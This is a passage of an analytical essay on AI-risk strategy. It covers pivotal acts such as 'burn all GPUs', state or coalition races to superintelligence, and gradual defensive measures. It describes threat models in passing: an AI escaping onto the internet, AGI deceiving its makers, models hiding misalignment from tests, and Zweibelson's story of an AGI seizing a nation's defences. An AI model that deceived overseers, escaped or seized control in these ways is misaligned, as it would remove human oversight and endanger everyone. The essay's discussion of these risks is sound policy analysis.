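The researchers would also be in much the same position as Vinge's prisoner, who Vinge expected would escape. Nobody outside could follow what the fifty were doing, so everyone else would have to trust that they were still sane and well-meaning after several centuries in a computer. The makers would first have to trust the limited AI, because a faulty scanner might produce fifty minds that only resembled the originals.

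### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train most advanced AI. He uses the example as a rough measure of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop other developers from destroying the world over the next few months or years. He says he does not advocate burning GPUs.

He considers burning all GPUs a mild overestimate of what would be enough. He admits that if it were the smallest sufficient act, he could no longer deny that he was proposing it.

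The measure is useful for testing ideas about alignment. Yudkowsky asks how someone could use a proposed method to align a system that can shut down every GPU in the world. Often the system could not do anything that big, or the method would not be enough to align one that could. For instance, Yudkowsky thinks a language model released on social media to improve public debate with well-sourced arguments would be nice to have, but it wouldn't prevent a competitor from building a lethal AI.

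He also picked the example because nobody should want to carry it out. The AI would have to act all over the world in complicated surroundings, so its makers would have to get many details of its alignment right. He told Ngo he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it. Like every act he considered powerful enough, it lay outside the range of politically acceptable ideas. His position is hard to judge because readers can't tell whether the unnamed act would be easier to align, or less alarming, than his example.

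Yudkowsky says such an act should suspend the development of dangerous AI until somebody deliberately lets it resume, and that a brief and costly interruption would not be enough. The 2022 LessWrong post objected to the use of "pivotal act" for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One reply pointed out that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using the time. If a project needs six years to secure a good future, a six-year delay is enough. But the project has to estimate that time correctly, and few research projects finish on schedule.

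### No realistic path

In another online discussion, a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would back the team that burned the GPUs. If not, the commenter expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team, seize its AI and use it for other purposes. Yudkowsky replied that even if someone solved alignment, he didn't see how anyone could realistically get into a position to carry out such an act. He didn't expect the owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, to knowingly go along with it, though he expected them to keep making AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as nobody seemed to be doing so on purpose.

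The closest Yudkowsky came to a scenario was an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, and the government of Singapore. The commenter was sceptical, because larger governments would be very tempted to take the AI from a small country, and would put that country under great legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying so much of other people's property. Yudkowsky did not know how to solve this social problem, but he still thought it looked much less impossible than alignment.

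Someone who accepts all six steps could therefore conclude either that careful developers should prepare for a pivotal act despite the odds, or that the world should try for the exception in the third step, a complete stop to progress. Yudkowsky saw little sign of such a stop in 2022, when some large developers openly scorned talk of safety. MIRI has since turned towards the second option, explaining in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become more hopeful, relatively speaking, about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

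*We should think about the pivotal act again* proposes a version without coercion, which it calls a "gentle foom" ("foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion). An aligned superintelligence would show what it can do, warn people about the danger, harm nobody and switch itself off. People would then decide whether to regulate AI.

This would be easier to defend in public than destroying other people's chips. But it prevents nothing unless people respond by regulating AI, and some governments might instead hurry to build their own superintelligence. It also requires the makers to align a superintelligence, whereas the sixth step is to use the least dangerous AI that can do the job.

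### The dispute over the term

Some objections concern the plan itself. Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal Act Intentions* that a team that intends to shut down other projects by force will become distrustful and rash. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects aligned AI to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one critic suggested that people would think more clearly about AI risk if they stopped using the term.

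The critic argued that the term "pivotal act" artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to invent heroic deeds. Complex systems seldom become safe through such deeds. Nuclear plants get most of their safety from many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing the next, even though an armed squad that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut down the reactor properly would have prevented that disaster.

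The critic also suspected that the term replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. The critic expected developers to have more reason of their own to align AI as it becomes more powerful, for instance because aligned systems perform better. This pressure might not be enough by itself, but enough pressures like it could lead to a safe outcome without any event that people recognised as decisive at the time.

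Bensinger defended the term. He replied that AI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future unless people deliberately take major actions. He argued that people can't use a rule of thumb about complex problems or heroes to recognize an exception, and that an absence of past examples is weak evidence about something as new as advanced AI. He thought the tidy problem only looks harder than the messy one, because people with a concrete plan have to face trade-offs that they can avoid while they stay vague.

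Bensinger is right that general rules can't settle the question, but part of his answer assumes there is no gradual route, which the critic disputes. The critic replied that this could mean either that no such route exists, which the critic found highly implausible, or that one exists but people won't follow it without a significant effort. The second claim is much easier to accept, and many people could share that effort over many years.

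In the invented example of twenty careless projects, halving each project's one in twenty risk would reduce the overall chance of a catastrophe from about 64 per cent to about 40, and halving the number of projects as well would reduce it to about 22. Many small improvements could achieve both changes. But if new projects kept starting, each with the halved risk of one in forty, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 92 per cent by the hundredth project. To be enough, gradual measures would have to keep lowering the risk or eventually stop new dangerous projects from starting.

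The LessWrong post called the term "pivotal act" valuable for a similar reason, though its writer was confused about how to think about such acts. Many plans sound somewhat helpful, but even all of them together might not get the world out of the period of danger. The writer suggested that people who reject the idea should stop using the term instead of watering it down.

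## The case for a state or alliance that gets there first

Yudkowsky could not see how a private team might carry out a pivotal act before the nearest government arrested its members. A government has its own soldiers, spies and courts, so it wouldn't have that problem, and it can also order the laboratories on its territory to stop. Some writers therefore want a state or an alliance of states to run the intelligence explosion, reach superintelligence before its rivals, and use part of its lead to make the AI safe.

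The fear that a foreign power will get there first predates this plan, and Chalmers had already encountered it at West Point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom explained that if the take-off is fast, the leading project may complete it before the next project has begun, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single authority that makes the highest-level decisions for all of civilisation. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), the military theorist Ben Zweibelson points out that a singleton could be an AI, a political group or an enhanced human. Its defining feature is that it can solve every major problem of global coordination.

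A singleton could end MIRI's "acute risk period" by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. But Bostrom only explains how one project could come to dominate. The winner might not be a democracy, and it might not control its own AI.

### How a short lead could decide a war

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the fullest case for a state project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress.

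Aschenbrenner sees a gap of about that size between Iraq and the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

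He thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough, because an AI with superhuman hacking skills could disable an older military before the AI's owners had built any new weapons.

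The Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do once a country has turned it into weapons and trained people to use them. A superintelligence might design a missile shield quickly, but somebody would still have to build it. Aschenbrenner expects automated industry to shorten this step, but he admits that unknown frictions could slow everything down. The case for a lead of months therefore depends mostly on hacking and other attacks that need little industry. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Destroying 99 per cent of a 300-warhead arsenal would leave three warheads, which might be enough to deter the attack.

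### Why he wants the government in charge

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than outright nationalisation. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He thinks the government will step in once it understands what the companies are building, but he leaves open whether it will do so early enough and competently.

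Part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a foreign intelligence service would wipe out the American lead at once if it copied a trained AI. If its government then took fewer precautions, it could run its own intelligence explosion faster and overtake the United States. He doubts that any private company can keep out a state that makes this theft its top priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), another call for a national effort, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

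Aschenbrenner proposes security mainly to keep spies out rather than to contain the AI. Guards and isolated computers could help with both, but he relies chiefly on alignment research to make the AI itself safe.

Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving such a powerful weapon under the command of a company's chief executive. Courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, while he says the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a good argument against private command, but it is less reassuring about public command, because officers can refuse illegal orders only while the army still needs them. He himself warns that a dictator with robot soldiers would not have to fear a coup.

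Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead lets a project slow down for safety. Suppose that halfway through the explosion the alignment tests look bad, and the staff need six months to find out why. A project with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind, so its leaders would probably carry on and hope for the best. Separate companies would find it harder to stop, since each would have to trust the others to wait. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would make such decisions well, but he thinks start-ups would probably do worse.

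He dismisses an early safety treaty as unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, both kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win everything.

Aschenbrenner would negotiate only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. His model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Within the winning side, he wants an alliance like the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to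 use it without each other's consent.

This offer would come when the rival can see it is about to lose, which gives it a strong reason to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger. The rival would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon disarm it at will. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* adds that a late deal would be harder to verify after both sides had spent years producing chips in a hostile atmosphere. The Project prefers a different plan to a unilateral American lead, which it also criticises for concentrating power. Still, it thinks a world without government oversight would be even worse, because at least one laboratory would very probably rush towards a misaligned superintelligence.

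### The coalition version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a broader version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", a term he took from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny chips to its adversaries and scale up its AI quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

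The entente's members have to stay ahead until joining them becomes more attractive than resisting, which could take years. Because this plan needs no single decisive act, it is more acceptable than burning every GPU, but it also gives rivals time to catch up.

By January 2026 Amodei was stressing the dangers more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it deeply unclear whether humanity's political systems are mature enough to wield such power. He argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. The Decoder reported that he still favoured using AI to weaken autocracies from within, but only in ways that would not make democracies resemble them. He also worried that, with autonomous weapons, too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

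In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right about their speed, a government would have trouble managing an explosion that changes the situation every week.

Anthropic still holds that democracies should lead in AI. In a 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, it argued that computing power is the most important ingredient of advanced AI, that democracies have a substantial lead in it, and that their main task is to avoid squandering that lead.

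According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays. A course page at Aalborg University puts the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion. Both men therefore have a financial stake in the technology they want their side to lead in. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, though it doesn't refute them.

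Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, separates Aschenbrenner's forecasts from the politics, which is sensible because he could be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about how governments will respond. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, for example, accepts that AI will soon be able to automate all cognitive jobs and will be essential to military competition, but denies that the national security state must therefore take over the research. A government can buy decisive weapons from companies it doesn't run.

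### What use is a lead in something nobody can control?

Max Tegmark, a physicist whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works on AI safety, attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024. He called a race to AGI a "suicide race". Unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, he argued that both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI, because people are closer to building it than to controlling it.

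Tegmark points out that most alignment work on chatbots trains them not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. A coalition that scaled up quickly would therefore probably reach AGI with no way to control it, in which case its lead would only make it the first to lose control.

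He also thinks the strategy would cause the race it is meant to win, because if the West pursues it, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to go faster. He would rather each country adopt safety standards that allow controllable AI tools but keep AGI off the market until its developers can show, with numbers, that it is safe.

Aschenbrenner's essays, published four months earlier, contain a reply. He agrees that superintelligence is dangerous, but he thinks this makes a lead more valuable, because only a project that is well ahead can pause to work on control without being overtaken. Supporters can also deny that reaching AGI means losing control of it. If a project can create and test an AGI in a sealed laboratory, it has time to find problems before anyone releases the system.

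The disagreement is largely about how much time alignment needs. If it needs another year of work, a two-year lead could save everyone, but a two-month lead probably could not. If it needs twenty years, neither lead is enough, and Tegmark is right that the race has no winner. His case is also stronger if racing makes China speed up, because that would shrink the coalition's lead.

The two sides may also disagree about which disaster is more likely. Amodei has estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent. One commenter on Tegmark's post guessed that Amodei puts the chance of near-permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, much higher, at 50 to 75 per cent. If the guess is right, it helps explain why a thoughtful person might join such a race.

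Suppose, using invented figures, that permanent dictatorship is half as bad as losing control of AI, and that holding back has a 60 per cent chance of leading to dictatorship. Holding back is then as bad as a 30 per cent chance of losing control. A race that was certain to prevent the dictatorship would be worth running if it carried less than a 30 per cent chance of losing control. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the rivals agree to slow down together, which might reduce both dangers.

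### Superintelligence in military writing

In *Singularity Race*, his master's thesis for the US Army's Command and General Staff College, Army major Kyle Hopkins (2022) examines how an adversary with the same kind of lead could use a superintelligence against the United States. He counts five earlier military revolutions in Western history, from the creation of the modern nation state to nuclear weapons. Each gave its first adopters an advantage that lasted until others adopted it too. He thinks superintelligence could be the next, and calls it an extreme risk to future operations in the medium and possibly the near term. These are a student's opinions, not Army policy.

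If superintelligence followed the same pattern, the leader's advantage would be temporary. Hopkins's adversary tries to make it permanent by protecting its superintelligence and whoever controls it, and by preventing, destroying or degrading any others. It also weakens the great powers and keeps making its own AI more intelligent. Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act to suppress other superintelligences, while Hopkins describes suppressing them as how a hostile state would stay ahead.

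Many of the abilities Hopkins lists need no new weapons, such as taking over computer networks, impersonating people in real time, manipulating behaviour and raising insurgent forces. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim that even a short lead might matter. But Hopkins was working out what a hypothetical system could do, so the list isn't evidence that a real one would succeed.

In Zweibelson's view, ordinary strategy stops applying when people can no longer understand the strategy being used. Humans have operated every weapon so far, from the chariot to the drone. An AI that devised strategy, conducted diplomacy and managed an entire defence department might develop ideas about war that no human could follow. Its commanders could not judge its plans, so they would be in charge only in name. Zweibelson thought such an AI might end war, or set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and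 those who were trying to build one. In 2023 he thought all this was decades, if not centuries, away.

By February 2026 he expected it within a decade. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. A country without its own AGI would have no defence or deterrent against an enemy that used one for evil. Even with one, a country would soon be unable to apply today's alignment techniques, because its engineers would no longer understand the AI's code.

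He illustrates the danger with a story in which China and the United States each have an AGI, and the American government has seized control of OpenAI's. The American system insists that only it can protect the country from its Chinese counterpart, and in May 2030 it takes control of all national defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese system judges an attack almost certain and responds. The two AIs destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. They do not directly harm any people, because the rules forbid it, but humanity is left with seventeenth-century technology and neither country knows whether it won.

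In the story, controlling how the AIs behave does not control the effects of their behaviour. Both systems obey the rule against harming people, and civilisation collapses anyway. Zweibelson still wants the free world to win the race, and to avert the risks that any winner would face. He accepts Aschenbrenner's fear of losing and much of Tegmark's fear of winning, and leaves a project's leaders to address both.

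*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, compares much of the talk about AGI to religious prophecy of the end times and describes it as close to hysteria. That criticism doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, but it is a useful warning that a scenario with a precise date can easily seem better supported than it is.

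### What governments are doing

The state project exists mostly as a proposal. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In mid-2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) still described AI development as mainly private, with minimal oversight, and treated direct government control as a scenario to prepare for.

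The closest thing to such an effort in Washington, at least by name, is the Super Intelligence Force. President Donald Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

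Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the force, despite its name, coordinates federal policy and will not work as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. The companies keep their laboratories, and the accord they signed at the White House a few days earlier is voluntary.

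Aschenbrenner was right that the national security state would become more involved around this time, since the country's top intelligence official now leads the effort. The merged laboratory he predicted has not appeared, though his deadline runs to 2028. A project could in principle be kept secret, as the Manhattan Project was even from the vice president. But the project Aschenbrenner describes would be hard to hide because it includes a trillion-dollar computing cluster that needs 100 gigawatts of power.

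Trump's stated aim is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and the administration argues that too much regulation could weaken the United States against China, as Financial Express reports. These statements match the advocates' case for being ahead. But the advocates' case for safety also requires a government that would give up six months of its lead if the tests looked bad, and the announcement, as Mint quotes it, contains no such commitment.

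The advocates' picture of China is also largely a forecast. In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete if its government mobilised. He said it could already make adequate chips, had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and could steal the algorithms it lacked. None of this establishes that Beijing has begun a project to build superintelligence.

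## The case for many partial measures instead of one act

A private pivotal act and a state-led race both depend on one project getting far enough ahead to overrule everyone else. In 2022 two AI researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, argued that people could make the world safe from dangerous AI without any such project. Both took the danger seriously, but they wanted many people and institutions to reduce it a little at a time, and they considered plans for one decisive act unnecessary and harmful.

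### What the plan does to the people who hold it

Critch wrote *Pivotal Act Intentions* after meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force. He counted any method as force if it violated property rights or the norms of public communication, or threatened to. The laboratory might hack into its competitors' computers and wipe their data, send out tiny robots to destroy their chips, flood the media with campaigns to get them shut down by legal means, or demonstrate one of these powers and threaten to use it.

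Critch first objects that, in the years before the act, the laboratory has to hire people who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then stop wanting to help. Trust inside the laboratory also suffers as the staff grows, because colleagues know each other less well and a new employee who questions the plan can look like someone who might betray it. If the laboratory ends up with a powerful AI, the team will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch expects this pressure to lead to rash decisions that make a catastrophe more likely.

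The head of the laboratory would also worry that an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is, and may steal a copy of the AI.

Critch presents all this as a prediction and doesn't cite a laboratory where it has happened. He thought the leading AI companies had been wise to avoid such plans.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one safe project would not stop others from building an unsafe AGI. He denies that the first developer must therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Somebody may have to stop the dangerous projects, but that need not be the developer, and whoever does it need not use AGI.

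His alternative begins before anyone has AGI. A company will probably develop systems with other surprising abilities first, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who have no stake in the matter. For example, it might let officials watch its system break into a replica of a power company's network. Outsiders who had thought this impossible could then help design and pass regulation.

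Several commenters replied that believers in pivotal acts are just much more pessimistic about institutions, and aren't committing a fallacy. One argued that telling a worried researcher that stopping AI is the United Nations' job is no use if the researcher can't make the United Nations care. "Humanity should do X", the commenter wrote, "is not a plan." Another suspected that many supporters of a pivotal act also think it would probably fail, but consider regulation even less likely to work.

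These replies are fair to Yudkowsky, whose version of the argument includes the premise that people need AI to stop the other developers. Critch is right that the conclusion doesn't follow without that premise, but the premise makes the argument much stronger, and the dispute is about whether the premise is true.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Critch objected that Wentworth had left out the fear and panic that the intention to act alone would cause beforehand. Wentworth replied that, even allowing for others' reactions, a team that aimed to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Neither supported his position with an estimate that others could check.

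Another commenter saw the choice as a trade-off. A team with unlimited technical or political ability wouldn't need the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch preferred this to a choice between extremes. The commenter added that a shock doesn't make politicians wiser, though it may change their priorities. Someone who had met the drug regulators and prepared factories and trial designs before COVID-19 arrived could have won approval for a vaccine much faster. On this view, people who want to regulate AI should have their proposals ready before the demonstration that makes governments listen.

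### Who should hold the off switch

Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to destroy AI hardware for emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country that is building AGI unsafely. His example is a device that emits an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, without a nuclear explosion. He prefers such tools to bombs or mass manipulation because they do less damage to everything else.

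He does object to AI developers planning to build these tools themselves. An AGI that carries out the attack, or only designs it, may be deceiving its makers in ways they don't understand. The plan would also frighten other companies well before any attack, because staff who change jobs would spread the news. Competitors would fear for their physical safety as well as their property, and would take more risks to reach AGI first.

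Most people accept that the police may break down a door in an emergency but would worry about a locksmith who planned to. Critch's distinction is similar. It works best within one country, where a government can authorise the emergency tools and a court can review their use. It is less helpful between countries, because someone has to decide which nation is irresponsible, and that nation will probably dispute the decision.

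The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a compromise. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act was probably a bad idea, but thought that a well-meaning team that found itself able to stop all competing projects should perhaps do so. The team would have just learned that take-off was fast and that existing regulation was too weak to stop them. He doubted that such a norm would speed up the race, because good teams should be equally happy for any other good team to act. But that requires each team to recognise the others as good, and Critch's concern is that such plans destroy trust.

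### A pivotal process

In June 2022 Critch published a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. In it he agreed that humanity needs to make a large change of course, but he objected to relying on a single person, institution or AI for the whole change. He called a change brought about by many of them a *pivotal process*.

He gave the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of pulse emitters could also disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and each state installed them on its own territory.

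Critch asked readers to assume that the system would work, because he wanted to discuss how people might bring it about. He thought a process was safer than a single act because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thought it was easier, since no single group would alarm others by preparing to overrule everyone, and no laboratory would need to hire people who think like villains. He did not claim that humanity would manage the necessary coordination.

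Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter suspected that a non-nuclear emitter would in practice resemble a missile with a small warhead, and asked what would happen after a false alarm, or if the suspicious computer was in Russia or China.

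This is a strong objection to the example. Countries that choose to install emitters protect themselves only from AI at home, and a coalition that forces the rest to join is starting to carry out a pivotal act. Still, unlike burning every GPU at once, a system that spreads gradually gives people a chance to notice mistakes in one country before the next one copies them.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes a milder measure, a "digital immune system" for the United States. It would use AI models that learn what normal activity looks like, spot deviations such as phishing emails or malicious DNA designs, and contain threats before people notice them. Companies and agencies could adopt the models one by one without threatening anybody. The models would make some attacks harder, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

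### Christiano's gradual route

Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's list of dangers the same year, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, arguing that aligned AI could reduce the danger in at least three ways without any single decisive event.

Aligned AI could advance alignment research, making later, stronger systems safer. It could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, which would help people agree on rules. It could also use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. An AI that escaped today might find thousands of unpatched computers to hijack. If aligned systems had already found and fixed the flaws, the escaped AI would have fewer places to run.

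These contributions can accumulate only if there is time for them. Christiano expects AI to gradually get better at improving itself, by doing research much as people do, with no threshold after which one system suddenly pulls far ahead of the others. He argues that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs will have either killed people in more mundane ways or transformed research. Other like-minded alignment researchers expect several projects to stay close in capability, with early evidence of misalignment and perhaps some smaller disasters.

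One reader compared this to the hope, held by some people who want to live forever, that medicine will one day add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Safety measures could gain time in the same way, with each one lasting until the next is ready. How fast the risk falls matters a great deal. In an invented example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent in the first year. If it halves every year after that, the total risk over all future years is about 19 per cent. If it falls by only a twentieth each year, the total is about 87 per cent.

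Christiano also expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly accelerate alignment research too. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work suggests that at least one company is near that point. But one commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a review of how Yudkowsky's list has aged, argued that Anthropic's own reports show declining assurance that its models are aligned. Anthropic's tests rely partly on models being unable to hide their misalignment, which the commenter thought was becoming a less safe assumption. This is one reader's interpretation, and declining assurance could also mean that the company has become better at noticing problems.

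The review also supports Christiano by noting that the sharp jump in capability Yudkowsky expected has not happened, even though developers already use AI heavily in their research. A commenter replied that this is unsurprising while human researchers still slow the process down. Christiano seems to have become less sure of a slow take-off, which he defines as one where the economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. He once put the chance of a fast take-off at around 30 per cent, but another commenter reported a recent conversation in which he gave a slow take-off only a 40 per cent chance. A fast take-off in his sense would not necessarily give one project a huge lead, but it would leave less time for each partial measure to work.

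### Do institutions respond to evidence?

Critch and Christiano both rely on institutions to act on what they learn. Yudkowsky thought governments would never build Critch's emergency switch, and challenged him to start with what should be a much easier task, getting gain-of-function research banned. In this research, scientists make pathogens more dangerous to understand them and their potential to cause pandemics.

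Wentworth made the same comparison in more detail. He argued that governments had ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and had seen demonstrations of how frightening it could be, yet still had not banned it. He thought AI was a harder case, because its worst problems are harder to notice than a plague and there is far more money to be made from it. Another commenter thought governments might react more strongly to AI, because a system that could overthrow them would threaten them more directly than a virus does.

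The United States has since gone part of the way towards a ban. In May 2025, President Trump issued an order against federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to put a new policy in place, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Within two days the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of life science, stopped considering new grants for such work. In June it announced that it would suspend existing ones, as Reason (2025) reported. The full policy was due in early September 2025 but did not come out until 20 July 2026.

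The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society, for example by making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't outlaw privately funded research, and according to a footnote, stopping it would require legislation. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Scientists can also still design dangerous organisms on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list.

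Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance on the new U.S. rules for risky pathogen research. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

So more than four years after Yudkowsky's challenge, nobody has met it. The episode is still evidence that governments sometimes respond, since the NIH acted within days of the president's decision. But that decision came after a pandemic that had killed millions, and the administration justified it partly by citing the NIH's involvement with a laboratory in Wuhan, where the pandemic began. Critch, by contrast, hoped a demonstration could persuade governments before a disaster happened. A ban on public funding would also have little effect on AI, since private companies do most of the development.

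The American government's response to AI itself has been weaker so far, amounting mainly to the voluntary White House accord and a Super Intelligence Force that has yet to report. Public opinion gives more reason for hope. *Have we already lost?*, an essay on the prospects for AI safety, notes that Americans remain very sceptical of AI and of big technology companies. It also suggests that no major actor would release a misaligned superintelligence out of malice, and that most would oppose anyone who tried. But a developer who wrongly believes its system is aligned can do the same damage.

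Christiano shares many of these doubts. He doesn't expect a strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious risk of catastrophe every year, and he thinks the world might respond unproductively even then. In 2019 he thought humanity had even odds of rising to such a challenge, but its handling of COVID-19 made him less confident.

Christiano still preferred ordinary political influence to a pivotal act. A laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Choosing that route over persuasion requires extreme confidence that persuasion will fail, and he didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to have it. Christiano granted that a policy success of this kind would be unusual in history, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival. Yudkowsky's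 estimate is so low that a plan could have much better odds and still probably fail.

Pessimism about institutions may also make them less effective. In a preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky passed on a reminder from Critch that pessimism about cooperation between AGI groups "can be a self-fulfilling prophecy". A laboratory that expects no help from governments won't spend much time briefing them, which makes them less likely to help.

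### Can defence keep up with attack?

Even if institutions respond well, they may not stop every dangerous project, which leaves defence as the remaining protection. A commenter on Critch's first essay asked why a safe AI couldn't protect people while other projects continued. It could design vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked, and help rivals reach agreements. The safe project might also grow faster than the others because of its early lead. The commenter later acknowledged that safety takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

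Attackers also have a structural advantage, because defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. If defences stop 99 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attacks succeeds is about 63 per cent. The post also suggests that defensive AI could become essential, and that if it clearly shifted the balance towards defence, the world would depend less on difficult agreements such as a pause.

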